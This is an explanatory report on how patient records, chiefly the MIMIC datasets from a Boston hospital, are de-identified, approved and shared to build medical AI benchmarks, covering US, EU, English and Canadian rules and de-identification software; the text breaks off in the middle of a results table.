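# How patient records are governed when they are used to build AI evaluation datasets

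## How patient records become tests for AI

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers, which researchers use to measure and compare models. Many well-known benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others use retrospective records, which hospital staff created to care for patients and researchers later reused. Governing these records means deciding who may turn them into a test, what must be removed first, and who may see the result. Much of the English-language work draws on records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. These records are known as MIMIC, short for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care.

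### What a health record contains

An electronic health record is a collection of everything recorded in a hospital's computers while staff care for a patient. Most of it takes one of four forms.

The patient records used to build AI tests include coded tables, free-text notes, scans and signals. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes tables in which a single row may record a laboratory result, a bacterial culture, a drug order, a move between wards or a billing code for a diagnosis. The note that test-writers use most is the discharge summary, in which a clinician recounts why the patient came in, what happened during the stay and what should follow. Scans include the 377,110 chest X-ray images listed in Brown University's guide to the MIMIC family. Signals are recordings such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. *From PhysioNet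 to foundation models* (Clifford, 2026) puts the MIMIC-IV collection at 800,000 ECGs, each about ten seconds long.

Privacy is only one reason few hospitals' records have become public tests for AI. The record systems were not designed for research, either. Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* describes how data is scattered across systems that hospitals bought for care and administration, and how academia rewards publishing an analysis more than preparing data for other people.

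### Exam questions and record questions

The usual example of an exam-style benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) report in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that OpenAI's models score above 95% on it. An exam question supplies everything needed to answer it except medical knowledge. *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the treatment for adenomyosis?", which can be answered from a textbook. It contrasts this with a question about how one patient's dose of nitroglycerin changed between two visits, which a model can answer only by finding both visits in the notes and comparing them.

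Clinical notes also read differently from exam questions. Exam questions are tidy and grammatical, while staff write notes full of abbreviations and structure them however they like, as Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BRIDGE*, which introduces a collection of 87 clinical-text tasks. A test can also reveal a record in stages. Garcia and his co-authors describe MIMIC-CDM, a test built on 2,400 MIMIC-IV cases of abdominal disease, in which the model must request examinations and results step by step before it names a diagnosis.

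One study offers decent evidence that a record-based test measures something an exam does not. Kweon and colleagues had clinicians grade models' answers to questions that other clinicians had asked about discharge summaries, then checked which benchmark ranked the models most like the clinicians did. EHRNoteQA matched most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would be an identical ranking). However, the same team built EHRNoteQA, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

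EHRNoteQA has since become easy for AI models. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, tested 24 models on it. GPT-5.4 scored 95% and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 92%, which leaves little room to tell a strong model from a weak one. Their replacement has 16,072 questions about 967 patients, in sequences where later questions build on earlier ones. Half the questions are about the content of the notes, and half are about where in the notes the evidence is. GPT-5.4 got 98% of the content questions and 88% of the evidence questions right. The best model got every question in a sequence right for only 52% of patients.

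Part of the extra difficulty came from using more of each patient's history. The new test includes up to five discharge summaries per patient, and average accuracy on content was about nine percentage points lower for patients with five summaries than for those with one. Test writers therefore have a reason to use longer and more specific histories as models improve.

### PhysioNet and MIMIC

PhysioNet is the online repository that distributes MIMIC. MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology runs it with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. PhysioNet's oldest dataset was a benchmark from the start. In 1975 researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital began to digitise ECGs, and by 1980 they had 48 half-hour recordings with each of the roughly 109,000 heartbeats labelled. They copied the tapes one at a time and mailed them to about 100 sites. Anyone with a program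 for detecting abnormal rhythms could then test it on the same heartbeats. Clifford, who has worked with the PhysioNet team for some 25 years, recalls that the collection became a standard for FDA approval of such programs.

Roger Mark and George Moody at MIT, Ary Goldberger at Beth Israel Deaconess, and Eugene Stanley at Boston University founded PhysioNet in 1999 and put the recordings on the web. PhysioNet now has more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries. Its catalogue held 500 resources in October 2026, and most of its datasets were added after 2020, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*. Machine learning researchers, once a minority among the signal-processing engineers, are now the dominant group of users.

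MIMIC took the repository from heart traces to whole hospital stays. Its third generation, MIMIC-III, became a standard source for clinical prediction studies after 2016. The first full version of MIMIC-IV followed in March 2021, and the current one, version 3.1, dates from October 2024; PhysioNet (2026) still featured it on its home page in November 2026. Johnson and colleagues give these counts, which they took at version 3.0 and which the small corrections in 3.1 did not change:

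| Part of MIMIC-IV | Contents | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 2008–2022 | emergency and hospital care | 364,627 |
| Hospital stays | 546,028 | 223,452 |
| Intensive care stays | 94,458 | 65,366 |

The notes form a separate dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427 patients. It has stayed at version 2.2 since January 2023. The tables gained stays from 2020 to 2022 in July 2024, so the notes are less up to date than the tables.

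In 2022 the MIMIC team withdrew 15,748 patients from the public tables to keep as an internal test set. Once test items are public, a developer may train a model on them, knowingly or not, and the model's score then means little. Garcia and his co-authors note that this problem, called contamination, is hard to detect when outsiders cannot trace what data a model was trained on.

### One record's path

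Suppose a woman came to the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess in 2015, spent some days in intensive care and went home. Nurses charted her fluids and blood pressure in one computer system, while her laboratory results, prescriptions and discharge summary went into another. At that point her record was protected health information (PHI) under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health data. HHS, the US health department, uses the term for individually identifiable health information that hospitals, insurers and their contractors hold or transmit.

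Before researchers could reuse her record, the hospital's ethics board had to look at the plan. Ethics boards review research on people and are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. The board approved the sharing of MIMIC and waived the requirement for consent, so nobody had to ask her.

The MIMIC team then listed everyone who had passed through the emergency department or an intensive care unit, and extracted their rows from the hospital's databases. They rearranged the rows into fewer, simpler tables but did not clean the data, so data-entry errors such as impossible blood pressures are probably still there. Finally, they de-identified the data.

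De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record no longer readily points to a person. The team removed the identifiers that HIPAA lists, replaced the woman's hospital number with a random one, and moved all her dates into the 22nd century by the same random number of days, so two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. Software searched the notes for names, places and similar details and replaced each with three underscores. TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* quotes the health department's guidance that the remaining risk is very small but "not zero". According to the same guidance, the Privacy Rule stops restricting the data once they count as de-identified. After that, any limits come mainly from the people who distribute the data.

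A distributor can choose open release, where anyone may download the files without approval, or controlled access, where somebody checks each request first. Most of PhysioNet's holdings are open, but MIMIC-IV and its notes are under controlled access. To use them, a person must sign a data use agreement (DUA), a contract that sets out what the user may do with the data.

Other people then write questions about the records. Early datasets used templates for this. In *Learning to Ask Like a Physician*, Lehman, Lialin and colleagues (2022) argued that templates failed to capture what physicians want to know. They had medical experts read more than 100 MIMIC-III discharge summaries and write over 2,000 questions, each linked to the passage that prompted it. Two years later, for EHRNoteQA, Kweon and colleagues gave GPT-4 the discharge summaries of 1,000 patients and had it write a question, a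 correct answer and four wrong answers for each patient. Three clinicians removed 38 of the questions and corrected 338 of the remaining 962 answers.

For *ArchEHR-QA*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) of the US National Library of Medicine started with messages that people had posted on public health forums and matched each to a MIMIC record that fitted it. In one, a 48-year-old describes fainting, eight days in intensive care and a heart catheterisation, and asks whether such a risky procedure was necessary. A clinician restates the question in professional terms, and the model must answer it from an excerpt of the matched note, citing the sentences it relies on. The current version has 167 such cases. The person who posted the message is not the patient in the record, and neither text was written for a benchmark.

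Each of these is a derived dataset, a new dataset made from an existing one, and each can be linked back to its source. Every EHRNoteQA item carries the patient's MIMIC number, and ArchEHR-QA has a file that matches its cases to the original notes. The MIMIC team advises authors to treat anything they derive as sensitive and to share it on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source. Kweon and colleagues did so with EHRNoteQA. *ClinicalBench* (2026) instead makes its questions, reference answers and model outputs openly available on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, while the MIMIC-IV notes behind them still require approval from PhysioNet. A question reveals less than the note it is based on, but it can still disclose medical details about a patient. For example, one of the sample questions in EHRNoteQA concerns treatment for an infection of the left breast.

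### Who controls what

Seven parties have a hand in the path from ward to benchmark, and their powers are very unequal.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Patient | Little, once an ethics board has waived consent |
| Hospital | The original records, and whether to share them at all |
| Ethics board | Whether researchers may proceed, and whether they must ask patients |
| Repository | What it publishes, on which terms, and whose requests it grants |
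| Benchmark author | Which patients and notes go into the test, what the questions are, where the finished test appears |
| User | Where the downloaded files sit and which models process them, within the limits of the DUA |
| Model provider | The servers that process the notes when a user tests a commercial model, and how long text stays on them |

One company's model can be used at several stages of an evaluation. In the EHRNoteQA work, GPT-4 drafted the questions, was tested on them and graded the answers, all through a HIPAA-compliant version of Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers ran the open models on their own machines, but when those models answered in free text, the notes still went to the cloud service because GPT-4 read the patient's discharge summaries to grade each answer. A hospital can refuse to release a record, but once a user has downloaded it, the hospital depends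 on a contract and the user's good faith.

### The conflict

Roger Mark, who died in July 2026, held that clinical data should be open to "essentially the entire world community of research people". Johnson and colleagues begin their paper on MIMIC-IV with a similar view, that broad reuse does the most public good, and immediately add that sharing has to protect patients. These two aims concern some of the same parts of the record, so even a careful editor can't simply delete the private parts and leave the medical ones alone.

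Names and telephone numbers can be deleted with little harm to the test, since a model needs neither to explain why a drug was stopped. Still, the deletions can cause damage. Kim and colleagues told their reviewers to discard any item where faulty de-identification had damaged the section headings that a correct answer had to cite. Other details are harder to remove because they can identify the patient and also make the record a good test. A hard question about a record depends on the order of a person's admissions, an unusual complication, or a change of dose after a particular operation. A relative or colleague who knows that someone had those operations in that order may recognize the patient without a name. An editor could blur the sequence and remove rare details, and software can now generate synthetic records, but each of these steps makes the test less representative of the patients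 on whom doctors would use the model.

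## Permission to use records without asking each patient

Nobody had to ask the woman treated in Boston in 2015 for permission to use her record, but the hospital still needed a recognised legal ground for using it. The federal HIPAA rules limit what a hospital may do with health information, whoever pays for the research. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, covers most federally funded studies and some private ones, according to HHS.

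Both define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A team that builds a benchmark for publication meets that definition, but a hospital that tries a vendor's model on its own records before buying it may not.

### What HIPAA permits

Patients can sign an authorisation for research, and hospitals usually seek one for clinical trials. For old records, hospitals mostly rely on routes that need no signature.

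De-identified data carry the fewest conditions, and a hospital may disclose them for research without board approval or a contract. The hospital can de-identify records through Safe Harbor, which removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, or through Expert Determination, in which a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. Someone still has to read the identified records to remove the identifiers. Hospital staff can do this as part of the hospital's own work, but outside researchers need some other permission first.

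A limited data set keeps more detail. Greenbush's *Limited Data Set & Data Use Agreement* lists the identifiers that must be removed, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and record numbers, for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Town, state, ZIP code and real dates may stay. Researchers need real dates to study, for example, the first weeks of an epidemic. The recipient must sign a data use agreement. HHS requires the recipient to safeguard the data, report any use that the agreement does not allow, bind subcontractors to the same terms, and neither identify nor contact the patients. HIPAA does not require a board to approve the arrangement, but the data remain PHI, so nobody may post them for open download.

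A waiver of authorisation lets researchers work with the full record. An ethics board, or a privacy board that exists only for this purpose, must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the PHI. To show that the privacy risk is minimal, the researchers need plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as the research allows, and a written promise not to pass the information on except in narrow circumstances.

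HIPAA separately allows researchers to use the records of people who have died. The researcher must state that the work concerns only the dead and needs their protected health information, and must provide proof of death if the hospital asks. Many intensive care patients die, so this can cover a sizeable part of a dataset, but it can't cover a whole dataset that also includes living patients.

A patient may ask the hospital for an account of its disclosures of her records over the previous six years. If the hospital disclosed 50 or more records under a waiver, it may instead give her a list of every study that might have included hers. The account does not have to cover limited data sets or de-identified data.

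### What the Common Rule adds

The Common Rule protects human subjects, whom HHS (2021) defines as living individuals. It applies to a records study only if the researchers obtain or use private information from which they can readily identify the person. The MIMIC team handled records that included names, so its work needed permission. A benchmark author who later downloads the de-identified files may not be studying human subjects under the rule. Under HHS (2018) guidance, the same is true of coded records in limited conditions, such as when the holder of the key has agreed never to release it. Ethical review therefore tends to happen once, when the source dataset is made, before anyone knows which tests people will build from it.

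Even identifiable records can escape the consent requirement. The Common Rule exempts secondary research, which HHS describes as reusing information collected for some other "primary" or "initial" activity, if any one of these conditions holds:

- The identifiable information is publicly available.
- The researcher writes down only what does not readily identify anyone, does not contact the patients, and will not re-identify them.
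- HIPAA already regulates the researcher's use of the information as research, health care operations or public health activity.
- A federal agency, or someone working for one, uses information that the government collected for other purposes, under specified privacy laws.

A hospital researcher who qualifies for the HIPAA condition still needs a HIPAA waiver to read identified notes, but no longer has to meet the Common Rule's longer list of criteria for waiving consent. *IRB Approval Criteria Guidance*, written for the ethics board of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, sets the HIPAA and Common Rule criteria side by side. The last column below gives the practical questions that each criterion raises for a records study.

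| Common Rule: waiver of consent | HIPAA: waiver of authorisation | What a board checks |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk to subjects | No more than minimal risk to privacy | Who sees names, where the linking file sits, when it is destroyed |
| Research not practicable without the waiver | Same | How many patients, how long ago, how many can still be reached |
| Research not practicable without identifiable information | Research not practicable without the PHI | Whether hospital staff could strip the records first |
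| No adverse effect on patients' rights and welfare | No counterpart | What a leak would do to them, and whether other laws give them a say |
| Patients told more afterwards, whenever appropriate | No counterpart | Whether a letter or public notice would help |

Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard suits a blood test better than a database, because the probability that someone will misuse a record depends on who holds it in ten years. One experienced member of the review board can approve many low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject a study.

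Hospitals can also ask for broad consent, in which a patient agrees in advance to unspecified future research. The form must describe the types of research, who might receive the information and how long they may keep it. It must also warn patients that they will not be told about particular studies and might have refused some of them. If a patient refuses broad consent, no board may later waive consent for research on that patient's identifiable records. This gives hospitals a reason not to ask, because a waiver remains available for patients who were never asked.

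### Anonymous and pseudonymised data in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data about a person are personal data if anyone could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Otherwise the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. Pseudonymised data, in which codes or substitutes replace the direct identifiers, are still personal data for anyone who can use extra information to restore the link. The GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers, so a file that passes Safe Harbor in the United States may still count as personal data in the EU.

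Under the GDPR, using personal health data for research without consent requires both a legal basis and one of the exceptions for health data. The research exception depends on EU or national law, so the conditions differ between countries.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether pseudonymised data were personal for a recipient who had no key. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in September 2025, in a case involving a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which winds up failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people who had commented complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them about this. The court held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that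 pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", and may fall outside the law for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on what the original controller can see when it collects the data, so the SRB had to tell them whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical words, so the same reasoning applies to it. A hospital that sends coded notes to a university and keeps the key must treat the notes as personal data and tell patients about the recipients. The university may fall outside the GDPR, but only if it has no reasonable way to identify the patients. This condition is harder to meet for a discharge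 summary than for a table of blood tests.

The definition of personal data has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it depend on whether the recipient of the data can identify the person. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package of amendments that includes this proposal. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states' position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The member states would also let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). None of these changes is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

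### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, will make a larger change. It came into force in March 2025, but its rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of record, and from March 2031 for genomic data and a few others.

Each country will have a health data access body. Researchers will apply to it for a permit, stating the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards. The access body will supply anonymised data unless the applicant shows that the purpose requires pseudonymised data. The permitted purposes expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, such as those in AI systems and medical devices, as part of health research meant to benefit patients or health systems. Nobody may use the data for advertising or to make decisions about a person's job, insurance or credit. Hospitals will generally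 have to hand over data covered by a permit, whereas US hospitals can decline.

People may opt out of these secondary uses at any time, without giving a reason, and may change their minds. An opt-out does not affect permits that the access body has already granted. Countries may pass laws that override opt-outs for certain public purposes.

Permit holders must work inside a secure environment and may take out only data that are no longer personal, which seriously limits what benchmark authors can publish. A company could measure its model on a million Dutch or Spanish records and publish the score, but it could publish the notes for others to repeat the test only if the notes were truly anonymous.

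### England and Canada

Since 2018, England has had a national opt-out covering the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. About one patient in twenty had opted out by 2022. The opt-out does not apply to data that are already anonymous, so these patients may still appear in an anonymised test set.

Researchers who need to use identifiable records without patients' consent apply for section 251 support, named after a section of the NHS Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group examines whether the work serves a medical purpose in the public interest, whether asking patients is practical, and whether anonymous data would be enough. It also considers how the researchers will inform the public. The Health Research Authority then decides whether to grant support. Support lifts the duty of confidentiality that would otherwise forbid the disclosure, but data protection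 law still applies.

In Canada, Article 5.5A of the Tri-Council Policy Statement, the research ethics policy of the federal funding agencies, lets a research ethics board allow research on identifiable information without consent. Six conditions must hold: the identifiable information is essential to the research, its use is unlikely to harm the people concerned, the safeguards are adequate, the researchers respect any preferences people have already expressed, seeking consent is impossible or impracticable, and any other necessary permissions are in place. Under the policy, inconvenience does not make seeking consent impracticable; the hardship must be great enough to jeopardise the research.

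A planned Canadian study shows how hard that test can be to apply. *Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation* (Shah, Abel and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test whether language models can extract facts from the charts of injured workers near Toronto. The team states that agreeing to treatment is not agreeing to research. It plans to seek a waiver under Article 5.5A because many of the workers finished treatment years ago and have lost contact with the hospital. But the pilot uses only 50 charts, and a clerk could write to 50 people in a day. The case for a waiver is stronger for the roughly 1,700 records that the team hopes to use later. By August 2026, the team had not applied to either of the two boards that must approve the work.

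### How researchers account for permission

Published studies usually deal with all this in a paragraph headed "Ethics". The same words can describe very different arrangements.

*Registered nurse effect on long length of stay* (Williams, Parker and colleagues, 2025) relied on a waiver of consent. The University of Arkansas team analysed de-identified records of 2,274 African American patients with heart failure, without using AI. Their statement mentions both a waiver of "documentation" of consent and a waiver of the consent process, which are separate decisions under the Common Rule. A waiver of documentation lets researchers skip the signed form, but they still have to ask for consent. Readers have to infer from the rest of the statement that nobody asked the patients.

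In *Causal machine learning for exploring radiation dose effects on mandibular osteoradionecrosis*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied jawbone damage in 931 Mayo Clinic patients treated for head and neck cancer. All of the patients had previously authorised research use of their records, so the review board waived only consent to this particular study. Patients can refuse such authorisation, but they decide before anyone can tell them what the research will be.

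*GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 600 surgical patients at a Taiwanese hospital to test whether a language model could assess patients before anaesthesia. On admission, every patient had consented in writing to the use of their data for care, research and "automated data processing". That last phrase comes closer to describing AI than the wording of most consent forms. But the same form covered care itself, and when every patient signs a form on admission, the signatures may reflect very little choice. The Common Rule tells researchers to seek consent in circumstances that minimise undue influence, which is hard to do during hospital admission.

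*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,396 chest X-rays from 27 hospitals in China. Authorised staff at each hospital removed the identifiers before any data left the site, and the analysts never saw patients' names. The team gives de-identification as the reason for waiving consent, but also explains that the waiver covered the clinicians, three of them co-authors, who handled records that still identified patients. This account is fuller than most because it addresses the stage at which permission is needed. In the part of the study that followed new patients, who could easily be asked in person, all 296 gave written consent.

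Of the four arrangements, removing names at each hospital most limits who sees them, and Mayo's prior authorisation gives patients the most say. A hospital could use both.

### Is asking really impracticable?

For a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, the practical case for a waiver is strong. Without one, the hospital would have had to trace every patient, including some who had died and many who had moved long ago. Those who replied would also differ from those who did not. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 eligible patients and found that about 67% consented. Patients who consented differed from those who did not in age, sex, health and other ways, but the direction of the differences varied. Losing a third of its patients in an unpredictable way makes a benchmark less reliable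 for predicting how a model will perform on new patients.

Defenders of waivers also argue that contacting people for consent would itself expose their identities. Williams and colleagues note that to ask 2,274 patients and 11,448 members of staff, the researchers would have needed the names that the hospital had withheld from them. This argument applies only to contact by researchers. The hospital already knows its patients and could write to them, or put up a notice and record refusals, without revealing anyone to the research team. England's opt-out works in roughly this way. Impracticability can justify not seeking each person's consent, but it is a weak reason for telling nobody.

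One objection is that patients could not have foreseen this use. People who entered hospital in 2010 might have expected a doctor to count their complications for a journal article, but they would hardly have imagined a company's language model answering questions about their discharge summary. The usual reply is that the risk to the patient depends on who sees the data, whatever the method of analysis. This is right about risk, but some patients object to the purpose or to the company that profits, and de-identification does not address those objections.

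Harm to groups gets even less attention. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Suppose a benchmark contains few patients from one minority, and a hospital buys a model because of its overall score. The people the model then serves badly may not be in the dataset, and a board that follows the rule will not consider the harm to them. Boards must check that subjects are selected equitably, which helps a little. Although the US criteria for a waiver would not have required it, Shah and colleagues plan to trace each kind of extraction error to the compensation or care decision it could affect, and record who would bear the consequences.

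The strongest reason for caution is that release is hard to undo. Clinical trial participants can leave the trial, but patients whose records entered a public dataset under a waiver usually do not know about it, and by the time they find out, thousands of researchers may have copies. A review board that misjudged the risk can suspend the study but cannot recall the files. This is a reason to set stricter criteria for waivers that lead to public benchmarks than for waivers for studies whose data stay in the hospital, though the US criteria are the same for both.

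### What patients say, and what they can do about it

Surveys find broad support for sharing patient records with researchers, but much less for sharing them with companies. In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, Jihoon Kim and colleagues (2019) gave 1,246 patients at two Californian academic hospitals a choice of what to share and with whom. Only 3.7% refused to share anything with their own hospital's researchers, compared with 28% for other nonprofit institutions and 47% for companies.

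*Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care Data* (Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar drop among 408 patients in London. About 78% were comfortable with the National Health Service holding their data for research, 66% with universities and 26% with technology companies. About 87% supported AI research on health data at a university if it addressed their concerns about privacy and consent. People who had already volunteered for research were more willing to share their data. *Clinical Trial Participants' Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing* (Mello, Lieou and Goodman, 2018) reports that 93% of 771 trial participants were likely to let university scientists use their data, and 82% were likely to let companies use it.

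The respondents were answering hypothetical questions, and people who distrust research may be less likely to fill in a researcher's survey. Even so, the two hospital surveys found a gap between patients' willingness to share with universities and with companies that is too large to dismiss. This is a problem for public benchmarks, which universities and companies can both obtain under the same terms. A waiver applies equally to patients who would share their records with anyone and patients who would share them only with their own hospital.

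A US patient who objects after their records have been shared has little recourse, as Matt Dinerstein found when he sued the University of Chicago and Google in 2019. He had been an inpatient at the university's medical centre in 2015, and the university later gave Google several years of patient records for research on predicting medical outcomes. The records had no names but included dates of service and free-text notes. A data use agreement forbade Google to identify anyone. Dinerstein argued, among other things, that the university had broken its promises of confidentiality and that Google could use what else it knew about people's movements to work out who the patients were.

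A federal district court dismissed the case in 2020. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on the different ground that Dinerstein had no standing to sue because he had not shown a concrete injury. He did not allege that Google had identified him or anyone else, and the court regarded the risk of future identification as speculative. It therefore did not decide whether the disclosure was lawful. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so a patient in his position would have to show that someone had been identified, which only the holder of the data is likely to know.

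## Removing identifiers from notes, tables and images

De-identification is the route with the fewest conditions for a US hospital that wants to publish records, but it works only if someone finds the identifiers. In a table, most of them are in labelled columns, but a name can appear in any sentence of a discharge summary, and in a scan it may be part of the image.

### The Safe Harbor list

eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists the 18 kinds of identifier that a hospital must remove under Safe Harbor. They fall into eight groups.

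| Group | What must go |
|---|---|
| Names | Names |
| Places | Every area smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people share them |
| Dates and ages | Every part of a date except the year; ages over 89, unless grouped as "90 or older" |
| Contact and internet details | Telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses |
| Numbers on file | Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
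| Vehicles and devices | Vehicle identifiers, including number plates; device identifiers and serial numbers |
| The body | Fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs and comparable images |
| Anything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

The rule also covers details about the patient's relatives, employers and household members. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) says a hospital may leave clinicians' names in, though MIMIC removes them. The guidance counts a patient's initials and the last four digits of a social security number as identifiers. If a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, the hospital must give the year of birth as "on or before 1920", because the exact year would reveal that the patient was about 100.

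The last group calls for judgement, as does the separate condition that the hospital must not actually know that the remaining details could identify someone. Two careful hospitals could therefore publish different versions of the same note. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Another example is the birth of an unusually large number of children at once, which newspapers would have reported. A hospital need not assume that every recipient has the skills of the researchers who publish re-identification studies. It may also keep "Newark, NJ" in a note if nobody can tell whether that was the patient's home, a previous clinic or the scene of a car accident.

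Tables are easier, but patient numbers need more care. Researchers need some number to link a patient's rows, so the hospital has to replace the real one. A hash function can turn it into a scrambled string that nobody can directly reverse, but record numbers are so short that anyone who knows the function can run every possible number through it and find the match. HHS therefore treats a code from a hash without a secret key as an identifier. A random number, which MIMIC uses, avoids this weakness as long as the hospital guards the list that links old numbers to new ones.

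### One note, step by step

Suppose the woman treated in Boston in 2015 was 91, and her discharge summary included this invented passage:

> Margaret Doyle, 91, a retired harbour pilot from Gloucester, came in on 3 March 2015 with chest pain. She has Parkinson's disease. We stopped her warfarin on 5 March after a bleed. Her daughter Anne (617-555-0142) will bring her back to Alder 4 on 19 March.

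A strict reader would mark ten identifiers: the patient's name, age and home town, the three dates, her daughter's name and telephone number, the ward, and her old job, since very few women have been harbour pilots. Suppose the software marks eight of these, missing the job and the ward, and wrongly marks "Parkinson" as a surname.

The team then decides what to put in the gaps. It can leave blanks, as MIMIC-IV does with its three underscores, or insert surrogates, which are realistic false names, places and numbers. As in MIMIC, it shifts all her dates, in tables and notes alike, by one random number of days. Her age becomes "90 or older". Finally someone reads the result, puts Parkinson's disease back, and takes out the ward and the job:

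> Ruth Keller, 90 or older, retired, from Lowell, came in on 17 August 2143 with chest pain. She has Parkinson's disease. We stopped her warfarin on 19 August after a bleed. Her daughter Joan (617-555-0178) will bring her back to the clinic on 2 September.

The bleed still comes two days after admission and the appointment two weeks after that, so a question about the timing of the warfarin would still work, but other questions would not.

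| Step | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out names | The rest of the sentence | Who did what, when a sentence mentions several people |
| Insert surrogates | Readable text, and who is who if each person keeps one false name | Real places, and so distances and local conditions |
| Shift all dates by one offset | The order of events and the time between them | The season, the link to outside events such as an epidemic, whether two patients were in hospital together |
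| Group ages of 90 and over | The fact of great age | The difference between 90 and 104 |
| Check by hand | Medical terms that software removed by mistake | Rare details that the reader finds too revealing |

Shifting dates also changes the day of the week unless the offset is a whole number of weeks, which matters if a note mentions "last Tuesday". A shift of a few weeks still reveals the year and roughly the season. MIMIC's shift into the 22nd century hides both, though the MIMIC-IV tables partly restore the year by giving a three-year range for each patient.

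Teams skimp on checking by hand because it is slow. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) cites an earlier measurement of about 87 seconds for a person to de-identify one note. At that speed, the 331,794 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV-Note would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, so nobody does this for a whole database. Benchmarks are much smaller. One person could read all 167 cases in ArchEHR-QA in a day or two, so benchmark authors have less excuse for relying on software alone.

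### How software finds identifiers

Detectors come in three kinds, and many working systems combine them.

The oldest tools for removing identifiers from notes use rules and dictionaries. The rules match the format of telephone numbers or dates, and the dictionaries list surnames and towns. These tools are fast and predictable, but "May" can be a month or a person's name, and no dictionary is complete.

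Trained taggers learn from notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. A tagger labels each word by its context, so it can recognise a surname that isn't in any dictionary. It also learns the writing habits of the hospital that produced its training notes.

A large language model needs only instructions and perhaps a few examples to remove identifiers from notes. It can work out from context that four digits in a nurse's note are a pager number. But it is much slower than smaller models. In Zambare and colleagues' tests, Llama-70B processed 10 words a second, while a tagger built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, processed about 2,000. A large language model may also alter text it was supposed to copy.

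Measures of how well a detector works use three counts: true positives (identifiers it finds), false negatives (identifiers it misses) and false positives (ordinary text it marks by mistake).

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

In the invented note, the software found eight of ten identifiers, so recall was 80%. Eight of its nine marks were right, so precision was 89%. Low recall exposes patients, and low precision damages the notes. Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of all words labeled correctly, which is close to useless here because nearly all words are ordinary. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's free tool Presidio scored 92% for accuracy on MIMIC-III notes, although it missed a fifth of the identifiers and two-thirds of what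 it removed was ordinary text.

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared the three kinds on the same notes. Burkin, an independent researcher, released a free toolkit called DeidSharp, which runs entirely on a hospital's own machine. These were its results on 844 identifiers in intensive care nursing notes from PhysioNet:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
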